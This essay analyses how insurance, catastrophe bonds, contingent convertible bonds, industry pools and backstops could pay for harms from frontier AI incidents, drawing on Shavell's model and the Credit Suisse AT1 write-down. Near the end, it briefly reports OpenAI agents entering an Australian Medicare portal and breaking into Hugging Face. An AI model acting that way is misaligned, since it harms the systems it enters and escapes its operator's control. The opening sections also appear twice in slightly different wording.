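# Financial instruments that cover liabilities from frontier AI incidents

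## What the instruments are for and what cover exists today

Several kinds of financial instrument could pay for the harm that a frontier AI system causes when its developer cannot. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of their systems took part in a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and banks across a continent, for example, the developer could owe more than it owns. As of late 2026, commercial insurers sell cover for only a small part of such a sum. Insurers, lawyers and economists have proposed other sources of money, mostly modelled on those in older industries. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs, come from hurricane and earthquake insurance. Securities that turn into shares or lose their face value after an incident come from banking. Industry pools, levies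 after an accident and government backstops have precedents in nuclear power and terrorism insurance.

All of these instruments are meant to compensate the people harmed and to give the developer a reason to prevent the harm. An instrument can do one and fail at the other. For example, a government fund that paid every victim at taxpayers' expense would compensate people fully but give the developer no financial reason to be careful.

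### Liability, limits and capital

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. A company can buy liability insurance against it. The company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer promises to pay the damages up to a fixed sum, the limit. Above the limit the company is on its own. Large companies therefore stack policies from several insurers on top of one another, and brokers call the stack a tower. (First-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a wiped database, is a separate product and does nothing for outsiders.)

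Suppose an insurer sells $100m of cover against an event that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would require a full payout. The insurer would pay out an average of $1m a year. The expected loss is that average as a share of the money at risk, here 1%. The premium has to be higher than $1m because, if the event happens, the insurer owes $100m and has collected perhaps $2m. The rest comes out of its capital, the money its owners have put in to absorb losses, and the owners want a return for leaving it there.

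Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which spreads a large loss over more companies. Collateral is cash or safe securities set aside in advance, in a separate account, for one kind of claim. A company's capital has to cover everything it owes and can run out, but payment from collateral doesn't depend on whether the company that caused the harm is still solvent.

### The judgment-proof problem

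Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In yearly terms his model runs as follows. A firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm H. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises

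x + p(x)·H.

The firm owns assets worth A, and no court can collect more than that. If the law makes it pay for any accident, at fault or not, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(H, A).

When A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. When A is smaller, the firm's calculation no longer depends on H. A firm with $20bn treats a $100bn disaster and a $10tn disaster the same, since it would lose $20bn in either. Society is best off if the firm spends on care until −p′(x)·H = 1, when one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The firm stops earlier, at −p′(x)·A = 1.

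Suppose an incident would cause $100bn of harm (H), the firm has $20bn in assets (A), and a precaution would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would save society an expected $500m a year (0.5% of $100bn), but it would save the firm only $100m (0.5% of $20bn), because the firm can lose no more than its assets. If the precaution costs $200m a year, its benefit to society far exceeds its cost, but the firm will not buy it unless it has more than $40bn in assets.

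Under negligence law, a firm owes nothing if it took the care a court considers due, which narrows the problem. If courts demand the $200m precaution, a firm with $20bn in assets that skips it expects to pay 1% of those assets, or $200m. A firm that adopts it spends the same $200m and owes nothing after an accident. The break-even point therefore drops from $40bn in assets to $20bn. Shavell found the same effect in general, with firms needing fewer assets to behave properly under negligence. This depends on judges knowing what due care is, and I doubt anyone can assume that they do for a technology that changes several times a year.

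## What the instruments are for and what cover exists today

Several kinds of financial instrument could pay for the harm that a frontier AI system causes when its developer cannot. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of their systems took part in a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and banks across a continent, the developer could owe more than it owns. Commercial insurers in late 2026 sell cover for only a small part of such a sum. Insurers, lawyers and economists have proposed other sources of money, mostly modelled on those used in older industries. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs, come from hurricane and earthquake insurance. Securities that turn into shares or lose their face value after an incident come from banking. Industry pools, levies after an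 accident and government backstops have precedents in nuclear power and terrorism insurance.

All of these instruments have two purposes: to get money to the people harmed and to give the developer a reason to prevent the harm. An instrument can serve one purpose and fail at the other. For example, a government fund that fully compensated every victim at taxpayers' expense would leave the developer with no financial reason to be careful.

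### Liability, limits and capital

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. A company can buy liability insurance against it. The company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer promises to pay the damages up to a fixed sum, the limit. Above the limit the company is on its own. Large companies therefore stack policies from several insurers on top of one another, and brokers call the stack a tower. (First-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a wiped database, is a separate product and does nothing for outsiders.)

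Suppose an insurer sells $100m of cover against an event that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would trigger a full payout. Averaged over many years, the policy costs the insurer $1m a year. The expected loss is that average as a share of the money at risk, here 1%. The premium has to be higher than $1m, because if the event happens the insurer must pay $100m and has collected perhaps $2m. The rest comes out of its capital, the money its owners put in to absorb losses, and the owners want a return for leaving it there.

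Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which spreads a large loss over more companies. Collateral is cash or safe securities set aside in advance, in a separate account, for one kind of claim. A company's capital backs everything it owes and can run out, but enough collateral can pay a claim even if the company that caused the harm is insolvent.

### The judgment-proof problem

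Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In yearly terms his model runs as follows. A firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm H. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises

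x + p(x)·H.

The firm owns assets worth A, and no court can collect more than that. If the law makes it pay for any accident, at fault or not, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(H, A).

When A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. When A is smaller, the firm's calculation no longer depends on H. A firm with $20bn treats a $100bn disaster and a $10tn disaster the same, since either one costs it $20bn. Society wants the firm to keep spending until one more dollar of care prevents only one dollar of expected harm, which happens when −p′(x)·H = 1, but the firm stops earlier, when −p′(x)·A = 1.

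Suppose an incident would cause $100bn of harm (H), the firm has $20bn in assets (A), and a precaution would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces society's expected loss by 0.5% of $100bn, or $500m a year, but reduces the firm's by only 0.5% of $20bn, or $100m. If it costs $200m a year, it is worth buying for society, but the firm will not buy it. The firm would need more than $40bn in assets for the precaution to save it money.

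Negligence law narrows the problem because a firm owes nothing if it took the care that a court considers due. If courts demand the $200m precaution, a firm with $20bn in assets that skips it expects to pay 1% of those assets, or $200m. A firm that adopts it spends the same $200m and owes nothing after an accident. The break-even point therefore falls from $40bn in assets to $20bn. Shavell's general finding is that firms need fewer assets to behave properly under negligence. This depends on judges knowing what due care is, which is a lot to assume for a technology that changes several times a year.

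Shavell also showed that a judgment-proof firm has too little reason to insure. In the example, full cover for $100bn at a 1% risk would cost $1bn a year even if the insurer added nothing for its own costs or profit. Without insurance, the firm expects to pay $200m a year. The other $800m would cover losses to other people that the firm would never have paid. A firm that considers only its own money therefore won't buy the cover, even if the insurance market works well, and this is the main argument for making cover compulsory.

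Full cover could also correct the firm's incentives. If the premium matched the risk, the precaution would cut it from $1bn to $500m, and a firm required to hold the cover would spend $200m to save $500m. This works only if the insurer can see the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays at $1bn, the insurer pays for any accident, and the firm has less reason to be careful than it would with no insurance, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

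### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

The $20bn in the example looks small beside the largest developers of 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.1tn on the shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It held $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale added roughly $79.4bn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company could pay a $100bn judgment from these funds. Its assets (A) would exceed the harm (H), so on Shavell's reasoning it would pay for the precaution.

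A is whatever the company still owns when the judgment arrives, perhaps years later, and the incident lowers A. A share price is a forecast of profits, so to pay claims with it, the company would have to sell new shares after the incident, at whatever price investors then offered. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer, even one that did not involve its own models, could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business.

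Anthropic's cash is also less available than it looks. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within twelve months. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and the company linked this mismatch to the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its bonds a rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade. After a bad enough incident, customers would leave, the fixed costs would remain, and people with damages claims would compete with cloud providers and lenders for payment.

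This objection is stronger for compensation than for deterrence. If a developer worth $1tn causes $100bn of harm and loses 95% of its value as customers leave and regulators step in, only $50bn remains, and the victims recover half of what they are owed. But the owners have lost nearly everything, many times the harm done, and anyone who foresaw that loss had ample reason to spend $200m on a precaution. The incentive is weaker when the harm exceeds the company's entire worth. It is also weaker in the situation Anthropic warned about, where a rival's accident would sink the developer's share price anyway, so its own precautions protect only part of its value. Many developers are also worth far less than $1tn, and the original example applies to them with little change.

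### The market in late 2026

Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale (Form S-1) became public on 26 October 2026. The company told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to match the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review reproduced passages in which the company described the market for AI-specific cover as "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms or at all. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the filing's summary of risks, which states that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient".

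Companies write such sections defensively. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that a long list of risks is normal for a company about to go public. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence about what insurers can supply. The filing also contains facts that are harder to discount. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit and pays rising prices for the insurance that protects its directors. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5bn copyright settlement, and copyright is among the most ordinary sources of AI liability.

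Insurers and brokers also report a shortage of cover. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50m, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A $100bn loss would be two thousand times that limit. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage of Marsh, said that there is too little capacity for every part of the risk, but that this is changing. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Both men earn their living from selling insurance and gain from talk of a shortage, but OpenAI seems to have met the same shortage as a buyer. It had secured only about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks by 2025 and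 was considering paying claims out of its investors' money, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*.

Lewin-Smith's remark seems to conflict with Shavell's argument that a judgment-proof firm does not want cover. Part of the explanation may be that firms want to reassure regulators and investors. A policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it, even when the limit is a fraction of the possible loss. That motive is enough to sell some insurance, but it gives no one a reason to buy $100bn of cover.

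For the businesses that use AI, the picture is one of cover that exists by accident and is now shrinking. Most commercial policies neither include nor exclude losses from AI, a state that insurers call silent cover, and the broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in that category, Hindustan Times reports. Insurers have begun to close the gap with exclusions. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that much of the US industry uses, offers three optional ones for general liability policies, as National Law Review sets out:

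- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. US insurers file their forms state by state, so the total may count one company's exclusion many times. A filed form is also only an option, though AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically. The number of policies that now carry an exclusion is probably smaller than the number of filings. An exclusion of claims "for" AI output is narrow, while an exclusion of any claim "arising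 out of" AI output can apply to losses with only an incidental link to it. Marsh has written to leading insurers to oppose the trend and will advise clients to take their business elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion.

Exclusions in customers' policies also affect developers. A hospital or bank whose own insurer won't cover a loss has more reason to sue the company that built the model, or to demand an indemnity from it before signing a contract.

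Insurers are introducing policies that expressly cover AI, mostly for small buyers. National Law Review reports that Cowbell will sell one from January 2027 to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. Bloomberg Law reports that some of these policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain. On a strict reading, that exclusion could apply to every frontier model.

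RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) is the most independent survey of this market. It reviews AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, and finds rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and the lawsuits centred on intellectual property. These findings help insurers price a policy for a customer-service chatbot, but they are much less useful for estimating a loss that would bankrupt a developer, because neither misinformation incidents nor intellectual property lawsuits resemble such a loss.

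### Why insurers hold back

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and for AI they have few. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI in the United States between 2020 and 2025. But insurers can use a lawsuit to set prices only after it has been settled or decided, and copyright suits don't help them estimate the cost of a cyberattack.

Insurers usually approach a new risk by selling a little cover, watching the claims, and selling more as their models improve. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this method fails for AI agents because they change too quickly. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the systems in use at the end of a one-year policy can handle tasks about eight times as long as those in use at the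 start, and last year's claims involve systems that no one uses any more. They would prefer that insurers set prices from tests of how a system performs now, much as cyber insurers use trial break-ins.

That remedy assumes that the insurer can inspect the system, which at present it mostly cannot. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, carriers do not know which models their customers run, for what purposes, or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist. This exposes carriers to moral hazard and to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. CSIS treats this lack of information as the most basic obstacle. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria of insurability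 outright and strained five more.

Even with better data, AI incidents would be hard to insure because many claims may arrive at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. One flaw in one model could therefore harm thousands of policyholders in the same week. Suppose an insurer has sold 100 policies of $100m each, and each has a 1% yearly chance of paying out in full. The expected loss is $100m a year. If the policies are independent, more than five will pay out in the same year less than once in 1,800 years, so $500m is nearly always enough to cover the claims. If all 100 customers instead depend on one model, and the policies pay out together or not at all, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs $10bn on hand, twenty times as much, and must earn a return on all of it. Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurers have not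 also covered many other insurers against the same model's failures.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to sell far more AI cover, but for this reason they advise insurers to consider, for now, excluding losses that start with a failure at the frontier developer supplying the underlying model.

They do expect the ordinary market to grow. They think businesses that use AI agents could buy towers of cover reaching billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on shared data and standards. The lead author works for a startup that sells AI insurance, so the date may well be optimistic. Even on that forecast, they place the largest losses, such as those from engineered pathogens or a loss of control over AI systems, outside conventional insurance. For those losses they propose catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

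### Who pays, when, and to whom

The instruments differ most in whose money is at stake and whether anyone has set it aside before the incident. Unlike the others, convertible and write-down securities bring in no new cash when they take effect. They reduce what the developer owes its investors, so the people harmed benefit only because fewer creditors compete with them for the developer's remaining assets.

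| Instrument | Who puts up the money | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | Insurers and reinsurers, from premiums and capital | After a valid claim, up to the limit | People harmed, on the developer's behalf |
| Collateral or trust fund | The developer | Before it trains or releases a model | People harmed |
| Catastrophe bond | Bond investors | At issue, into a separate account | The developer or its insurer, to pay claims |
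| Convertible or write-down security | Investors in the developer's debt | At issue; they lose their claim after an incident | The developer, which then owes less |
| Industry pool | Member developers | Each year, before any incident | People harmed by a member |
| Retrospective premium or levy | Developers still in business | Only after an incident | The pool or a public fund, then people harmed |
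| Government backstop | Taxpayers, who may recover some of it later | Once losses exceed private cover | Insurers, the pool or people harmed |

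## How banks' contingent capital works and how it has performed

Contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, turn into shares or lose their face value in a crisis. They became common only after 2009, when banks began to issue them in large amounts. Choi and Zhang (2025), in *Creditors, Shareholders, and Losers In Between*, count more than $714bn of these bonds from over 360 banks by the end of 2022, and consider CoCos a failure. Proposals for similar securities at AI developers copy the banks' design, so the record of CoCos is relevant to those proposals.

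### Capital and cash

A bank borrows from depositors, who can ask for their money back at any time, and lends most of it out for years. Suppose a bank owns $100bn of loans, securities and cash. It owes $70bn to depositors, $20bn to ordinary bondholders and $3bn to CoCo holders. The $7bn left over is the shareholders' equity. If borrowers default on $3bn of loans, assets fall to $97bn while debts stay at $93bn, so equity falls to $4bn. Total losses of more than $7bn would make the bank insolvent.

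Supervisors count equity and a few instruments that absorb losses similarly as capital. The capital ratio is capital divided by assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. International agreements negotiated in Basel have set a minimum ratio since 1988. The strictest version counts only shareholders' equity as capital. If every asset of the example bank counts in full, the bad loans reduce this ratio from 7% to 4.1%.

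A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash. Suppose a bank has $100bn of assets, of which only $10bn is cash. If depositors withdraw $30bn in a week, the bank has to sell loans quickly, and the losses from selling at a discount can make it insolvent. Converting a contingent convertible bond (CoCo) into shares cancels a debt and so adds to capital, but it doesn't give the bank cash to pay depositors.

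In 2008 governments had to supply the capital, because few private investors will buy shares in a bank that may soon fail. The US Treasury alone set aside $250bn. The regulators who rewrote the Basel rules afterwards wanted investors to commit in good times to bearing losses in a crisis before taxpayers did. The new rules let banks meet part of their capital requirement with CoCos, in a category called Additional Tier 1 (hence their other name, AT1 bonds). European banks liked CoCos because they could deduct the interest from taxable profit and did not have to dilute their shareholders. US authorities did not allow the deduction or count CoCos as AT1, and US banks have not issued them.

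### From issue to conversion

An investor in a CoCo pays the bank the face value in cash and receives a yearly interest payment, the coupon. The median coupon in Choi and Zhang's data is 7.125% of face value, while ten-year US government bonds paid 2.41% on average over the same period. The bank can skip coupons if its capital falls too low, and it never has to make up a missed one. Most CoCos have no maturity date, although the bank may buy them back after five years if its supervisor agrees.

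A contract can contain a mechanical trigger, a discretionary trigger, or both. A mechanical trigger is a number in the contract, usually a capital ratio. Deutsche Bank's CoCos, for example, had a trigger of 5.125%. A discretionary trigger takes effect when a supervisor declares that the bank is no longer viable. Supervisors can act before the bank's accounts reflect recent events, but investors cannot calculate in advance when they will.

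In the example, the bad loans have cut the ratio to 4.1%, below 5.125%, so the $3bn of CoCos stops being debt. The bank has $97bn of assets and now owes $90bn. Its equity rises from $4bn to $7bn and its ratio to 7.2%, slightly above where it started. The bank did not have to find a new investor during a crisis.

The contract's terms determine who bears the loss. Suppose the bank has 1bn shares, each with a book value of $4 after the loan losses. Four possible contracts would divide the $7bn as follows.

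| Contract term | New shares for CoCo holders | CoCo holders' stake | Old shareholders' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion at $10 a share | 300m | 23%, worth $1.6bn | 77%, worth $5.4bn |
| Conversion at $4 a share | 750m | 43%, worth $3bn | 57%, worth $4bn |
| Conversion at $1 a share | 3bn | 75%, worth $5.25bn | 25%, worth $1.75bn |
| Full write-down | None | Nothing | 100%, worth $7bn |

Just before the trigger, the old shareholders' stake was worth $4bn. A full write-down or conversion at $10 makes them richer at the CoCo holders' expense, while conversion at $1 costs them more than half of that stake. Regulators hoped that the fear of dilution would make shareholders insist on careful management, but this works only if the conversion price is low. Under a write-down, the CoCo holders are the ones with a reason to press for caution, and they have no votes.

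Large banks also issue bail-in debt, which is long-term bonds that supervisors can convert or cancel once a bank has failed, to restore its capital while they restructure it. A CoCo, by contrast, should convert early enough to prevent the failure. An international standard called TLAC (total loss-absorbing capacity) requires the biggest banks to issue bail-in debt. Switzerland's crisis plan for UBS, its largest bank, relies on this debt. The regulator FINMA judged the plan feasible in principle in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Swiss regulator approves UBS crisis plan*.

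### Disputes over triggers and terms

Accounting ratios change slowly. Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, paid the coupon on its CoCos in April 2017, a sign that it still met its minimum capital ratio. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail, because depositors were draining its cash. (Damages claims over an AI incident could take longer still to appear in a developer's accounts.)

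Share prices react within minutes, and some economists would rather use them as the trigger. But the price depends on whether investors expect a conversion. Suppose the example bank has lost only $1bn, so its equity is $6bn and its 1bn shares trade at $6. Its CoCos convert at $1 a share if the price drops below $5. If nobody expects a conversion, the price stays at $6 and none happens. If investors do expect one, they foresee $9bn of equity divided among 4bn shares, or $2.25 each, so they sell, the price falls below $5, and the CoCos convert. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, even though the bank's loans are the same in both cases.

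Converting at the current market price adds another danger, because CoCo holders could gain more shares by driving the price down just before conversion. At $4 a share, $3bn of CoCos becomes 750m new shares, but at $1 it becomes 3bn. Shareholders who foresee the dilution would sell too. Choi and Zhang cite a warning by the law professor Hilary Allen that CoCos could set off this kind of panic selling and short selling. A floor under the conversion price limits the damage by capping the number of new shares.

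Investors can also panic when a trigger is far away. Deutsche Bank reported an unexpectedly large loss in January 2016, and holders of its CoCos began to doubt that EU rules would let the bank pay their coupons. Its capital ratio was 10.7%, more than twice the trigger. The bank's market value later fell from $50bn to $16bn, but US authorities were by then seeking a $14bn fine, and the CoCos are unlikely to have caused most of the fall.

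Melin and Panjwani (2024), in *Optimal Design of Contingent Capital*, argue that the right terms, fixed at issue, would remove most of these problems. Theirs is a staff working paper of the US Federal Reserve, and the Fed does not endorse its conclusions. In their model the value of the bank's assets, A, drifts up and down without sudden jumps, and CoCo holders receive a share δ of the company on conversion. Shareholders do best if conversion happens when assets fall to

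A\* = γ/(γ + 1) · [(1 − θb)·Cb/r + (1/δ)·(1 − θc)·Cc/r].

Cb and Cc are the yearly coupons on ordinary bonds and on CoCos, θb and θc are the rates of tax relief on them, r is the risk-free interest rate, and γ rises as the assets become less volatile. Dividing a perpetual coupon by r gives its present value. The bracket adds the after-tax cost of the ordinary debt to the after-tax cost of the CoCos, with the CoCos' cost scaled up by 1/δ. Shareholders want to be rid of the coupons early, while A is still high, if they must hand over only a small part of the company, but prefer to wait if they must hand over a large part.

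A supervisor using the model would decide what capital ratio the bank should have after a conversion, and work back to the trigger ratio that produces it. Melin and Panjwani prove that for any trigger ratio, exactly one δ makes the bank reach it just as its assets reach A\*. For a bank with $70bn of perpetual bonds and $10bn of CoCos, their formulas and baseline parameters pair a trigger of about 5% with a half share for the CoCo holders, and a trigger of about 17% with a quarter share. (One sentence in the paper has dilution rising with the trigger ratio, but the proof agrees with these figures.)

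At A\*, shareholders are indifferent between converting and not converting, so they have no reason to manipulate the accounts or the share price. Each share price also corresponds to a single asset value, which rules out the self-fulfilling conversion described above. In the paper's simulations, banks with such CoCos take on less ordinary debt and can lose more before they go bankrupt. However, the model leaves out depositor runs. Its results also depend on assets crossing the trigger gradually, which is more likely for a loan book than for a company that one incident could ruin overnight.

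Full write-downs fit the scheme badly because shareholders who can cancel a debt and keep the company gain from the trigger, unless their shares are already worthless.

### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse had suffered years of losses and scandals when customers withdrew CHF 111bn from its wealth management business in late 2022. In March 2023 three US banks failed within five days, and investors began to ask which bank would be next. On 14 March Credit Suisse admitted material weaknesses in its financial reporting. The next day its largest investor declined to put in more money, and its shares fell 24%. cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* recounts that FINMA and the Swiss central bank announced that day that the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements. The central bank also provided CHF 50bn of emergency credit, but withdrawals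 kept growing.

On 19 March UBS agreed, under government pressure, to take over Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's shareholders received one UBS share for every 22.48 of their own, about $3bn in all. On FINMA's orders, Credit Suisse wrote its AT1 bonds down to zero, and their holders lost $17.3bn. The state promised to cover up to CHF 9bn of UBS's losses and backed up to CHF 100bn of emergency loans, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. By the end of the month Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168bn of liquidity aid, which the authorities later got back in full.

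In an ordinary insolvency, shareholders lose everything before any bondholder loses anything. At Credit Suisse, the CoCo holders lost everything and the shareholders kept $3bn. On the news, an index of CoCo prices fell relative to an index of other risky bonds, which it had closely tracked until then. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank had to reassure investors that under their rules shareholders would lose first. CoCo prices had hardly moved in 2017, when Banco Popular's CoCo holders lost their whole investment, but Popular's shareholders kept nothing either, and the entire bank was sold for €1. Melin and Panjwani think the treatment of shareholders explains part of the difference, and that Credit Suisse's size may explain some of it too.

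About 3,000 parties challenged the write-down in 360 proceedings before Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, according to a legal commentary by Bahar (2025). In October 2025 the court revoked FINMA's order in a lead case. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) sets out the reasons. The court found that the event required by the bond contracts had not occurred, because the bank had enough capital to meet the rules. FINMA's own announcement of 15 March strongly supports that finding. The court also held that the relevant article of the emergency ordinance FINMA had relied on was unconstitutional.

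The bondholders have so far received nothing. Khosa (2026), whose law firm represents claimants, notes in *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* that the court neither reinstated the bonds nor awarded compensation. The court suspended all the other AT1 cases until the Federal Supreme Court decides an appeal by FINMA and UBS. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the Supreme Court has ordered that the bonds stay written down in the meantime. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

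The evidence on how the Supreme Court will rule on the Credit Suisse bonds is mixed. It usually agrees with the lower court, according to *How Credit Suisse's CoCos could rise from the dead* (Proud, 2025). But in a ruling published in October 2026, it overturned that court in a dispute over Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and faulted it for reading the law too narrowly. The bonus case concerned an article of the Banking Act about pay at banks that receive state aid, so it does not settle whether a bond contract's trigger was met. A September ruling may be more relevant. In it, the Supreme Court gave the government wide emergency powers, with a reservation, according to *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (Bilanz, 2026).

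If the bondholders win, nobody knows who will pay them. Proud thinks UBS might have to, although UBS did not make the decision. The fund manager Mark Lieb, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025), ruled out both UBS and the Swiss taxpayer.

According to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*, a US appeals court ruled in July 2026 that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was immune from a $370m suit over AT1 bonds. Japanese investors have a separate claim before an international arbitration body.

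### A failed experiment?

Choi and Zhang do not think better luck or better lawyers would have saved Credit Suisse, because depositors in a run want cash and a conversion supplies none. A conversion also shows depositors which bank is in trouble. They compare Silicon Valley Bank, which had no CoCos but announced in March 2023 that it would raise more than $2bn of capital. Depositors took the plan as a sign of weakness and withdrew their money. In October 2008, by contrast, the US Treasury made nine of the largest banks accept public capital together, so that nobody could pick out the weak ones.

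They would therefore have supervisors convert CoCos early, at the supervisors' discretion and perhaps at several banks at once. If that proves too difficult, they would abolish CoCos. They admit that securities law may force banks to disclose what supervisors want to hide, and that bondholders at healthy banks would sue. The Swiss litigation makes early conversion look even harder. FINMA used its discretion at a single bank that was visibly collapsing, and it is still defending the decision three and a half years later.

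Melin and Panjwani instead want a rule exact enough that nobody has to exercise discretion. The record offers little help in choosing between the two approaches, because early conversion under a mechanical rule is almost untested. A falling capital ratio did not set off the trigger in any of Choi and Zhang's three cases. Deutsche Bank never came near its trigger, and at Banco Popular and Credit Suisse supervisors acted only once a run was under way, so the CoCos worked much like bail-in debt.

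Choi and Zhang think conversion could have helped Banco Popular by roughly doubling its capital ratio, but their own figures make this doubtful. The bank had €1.25bn of CoCos and about €11bn of book equity, so conversion would have added only about 11% to its capital, unless hidden loan losses had already consumed most of the equity.

The best defence of CoCos is that they made private investors bear losses of €1.25bn at one bank and $17.3bn at the other, Credit Suisse, although they saved neither. Unless the Swiss courts reverse the Credit Suisse write-down, that part of the regulators' plan worked, even though UBS still wanted a public guarantee before it would buy the bank. Investors also bought more than $108bn of new CoCos in the year or so after Credit Suisse collapsed, even though holders of its CoCos had lost their whole investment.

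## How AI harms differ from bank losses

When a borrower defaults on a $3bn loan, the bank loses its own money, and its capital ratio falls. If an AI system causes $3bn of damage to hospitals, the hospitals bear the loss. The developer loses money only if a court orders it to pay, it settles, or customers leave because of the incident.

A security copied from banking could therefore take effect very late. Suppose a developer has $100bn of assets and $40bn of debts, so its equity is 60% of its assets. In January 2027 its model causes $30bn of harm to other people. In February the ratio is still 60%. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and can be reasonably estimated. If the company can estimate only a range, and no figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, it records the lowest. A developer that expects to pay between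 $1bn and $30bn would record $1bn, and its ratio would fall to 59%. The ratio would drop to 30% only when a settlement or judgment required it to pay the full $30bn, perhaps in 2030, so a CoCo that converted when the ratio fell below 40% would take effect three years after the harm.

The developer's own costs can appear sooner. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a program in which a model acts on computers by itself) entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching its records for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100m of computing resources as compensation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI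 este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. At $500,000 a day, the search would cost as much in 200 days. OpenAI has to record the cost of the search as it spends the money, so a developer that never searched would report higher profits. OpenAI would record the $100m only if it agreed to pay or expected a court to make it pay.

### Putting a number on the harm

Banks estimate the average yearly loss on a loan as

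expected loss = chance of default × share lost after a default × amount owed.

If a $100m loan has a 2% yearly chance of default, and the bank would lose 40% of the money in a default, the expected loss is $800,000 a year. The bank estimates the two percentages from the records of many earlier loans, and the loan amount comes from the contract.

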